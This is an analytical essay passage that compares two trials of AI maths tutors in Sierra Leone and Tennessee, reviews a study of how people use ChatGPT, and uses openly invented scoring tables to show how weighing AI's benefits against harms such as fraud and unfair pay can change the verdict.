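*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half of the classes used Google's Gemini in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. The software was set to guide students through a problem instead of giving them the answer. Test scores in these classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations (SD) more than in the other classes. Because the trial had so few classes, the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly half an SD.

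Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The figure is this high partly because students there normally learn little maths in a year. The same gain would equal fewer years of progress in a school system where students learn more. Google was also testing its own product, though it registered its trial plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

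*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students in remedial maths sessions used Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, which is about what Khan Academy achieves without AI. Students rarely opened the tutor, and when they did, they seldom discussed any maths with it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could use it as a good tutor but that "most students don't use it that way". Low use is common. LA School Report describes another AI tutor that students were supposed to use for an hour a week but used for two to five minutes.

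| Trial | How students got the tutor | Effect of access |
|---|---|---:|
| Sierra Leone | Teachers used it in lessons | +0.26 SD |
| Tennessee | Students could open it during maths practice | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year, about the same as without AI |

The teachers' role is the most likely reason for the difference between the two trials. In Sierra Leone, teachers made the tutor part of the lesson, and 69% of students used it. In Tennessee, the choice was left to twelve-year-olds, who preferred to finish the exercise.

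Both builders meant to help students, so if the tool view's promise always held, both tutors should have made a clear difference. How schools used the tutors seems to have mattered at least as much as what the builders wanted. A builder's purpose can also fail because people don't use the tool, a problem that neither optimists nor pessimists discuss much.

### What would "mostly" mean?

The evidence so far includes both good and bad uses of AI. The exploitation claim is about which prevail, and an obvious way to find out is to count them. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, used software to sort about 1.1 million conversations by topic. Nearly 80% were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. About one message in ten was a request for tutoring or teaching. By the middle of 2025, more than 70%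 of messages were unrelated to paid work.

If every conversation counts equally, the exploitation claim is plainly false for ChatGPT, since hardly anyone exploits others by asking for a recipe or a clearer cover letter. But the researchers sorted conversations by topic, not by whom they helped or hurt, so "help with writing" could mean a tenant's complaint or a swindler's email. They also left out accounts that OpenAI had banned, which are the most likely to belong to swindlers.

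A count also gives a trivial use the same weight as a disastrous one. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what seemed to be senior colleagues. They were AI-generated fakes, and the employee transferred about $25 million to the fraudsters. In a list of uses, making those fakes would count for no more than writing a few birthday poems.

AI affects many people who never use it. Hospital software scored some Black patients as healthier than they were. No survey of chatbot conversations covers those patients, Uber's drivers, or the people in Kenya who read about torture to make a chatbot pleasant to talk to. A study of users will also tend to find satisfied people, because dissatisfied users can stop.

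Harms from AI often leave no record. An applicant whom hiring software ranks last usually hears only that someone else got the job. Benefits can be just as hard to see. A woman whose cancer a radiologist found with AI can't know whether two radiologists working without it would have missed the cancer. But companies have a reason to look for benefits and publish them. Google paid for a trial of its AI tutor and announced the result, while Uber's drivers had to use data protection law to learn what passengers had paid.

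Even with complete records, people would have to decide how much each effect matters. Suppose the people and companies in one town use AI 10,000 times in a month, and each effect is scored in points, with negative points for harms. All the numbers are invented.

| Use | Number | Points for each | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyday help, such as letters and recipes | 9,600 | +1 | +9,600 |
| Scans that catch a cancer earlier | 4 | +600 | +2,400 |
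| Driving shifts on unfairly low pay | 390 | −20 | −7,800 |
| Frauds | 6 | −500 | −3,000 |
| **All uses** | **10,000** | | **+1,200** |

About 96% of the uses are good, but the total is only just above zero. Small changes in the weights can make it positive or negative.

| How we judge the same town | Good | Bad | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Count every use once | 9,604 | 396 | +9,208 |
| Use the points above | 12,000 | 10,800 | +1,200 |
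| Count an early cancer as 2,000 points | 17,600 | 10,800 | +6,800 |
| Count harms one and a half times, because the victims had no say | 12,000 | 16,200 | −4,200 |
| Add six frauds that nobody reported | 12,000 | 13,800 | −1,800 |

The facts change only in the row about unreported frauds. In the other rows, people agree about everything that happened in the town but reach opposite verdicts because they weigh a cancer, a wage or a lack of consent differently. More data about AI won't settle that disagreement, though it would narrow the range of reasonable answers.

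Adding everything up also lets one group's gains cancel another group's losses. Better letters for nine thousand people don't help a driver on low pay, and exploitation is about how someone treated that driver. The claim is easier to test if it names a group and says what that group would otherwise have had. Researchers could do that for Uber because the drivers had records from before 2023. For most of the systems that now set people's pay or screen their job applications, nobody outside the company has earlier records to compare with.
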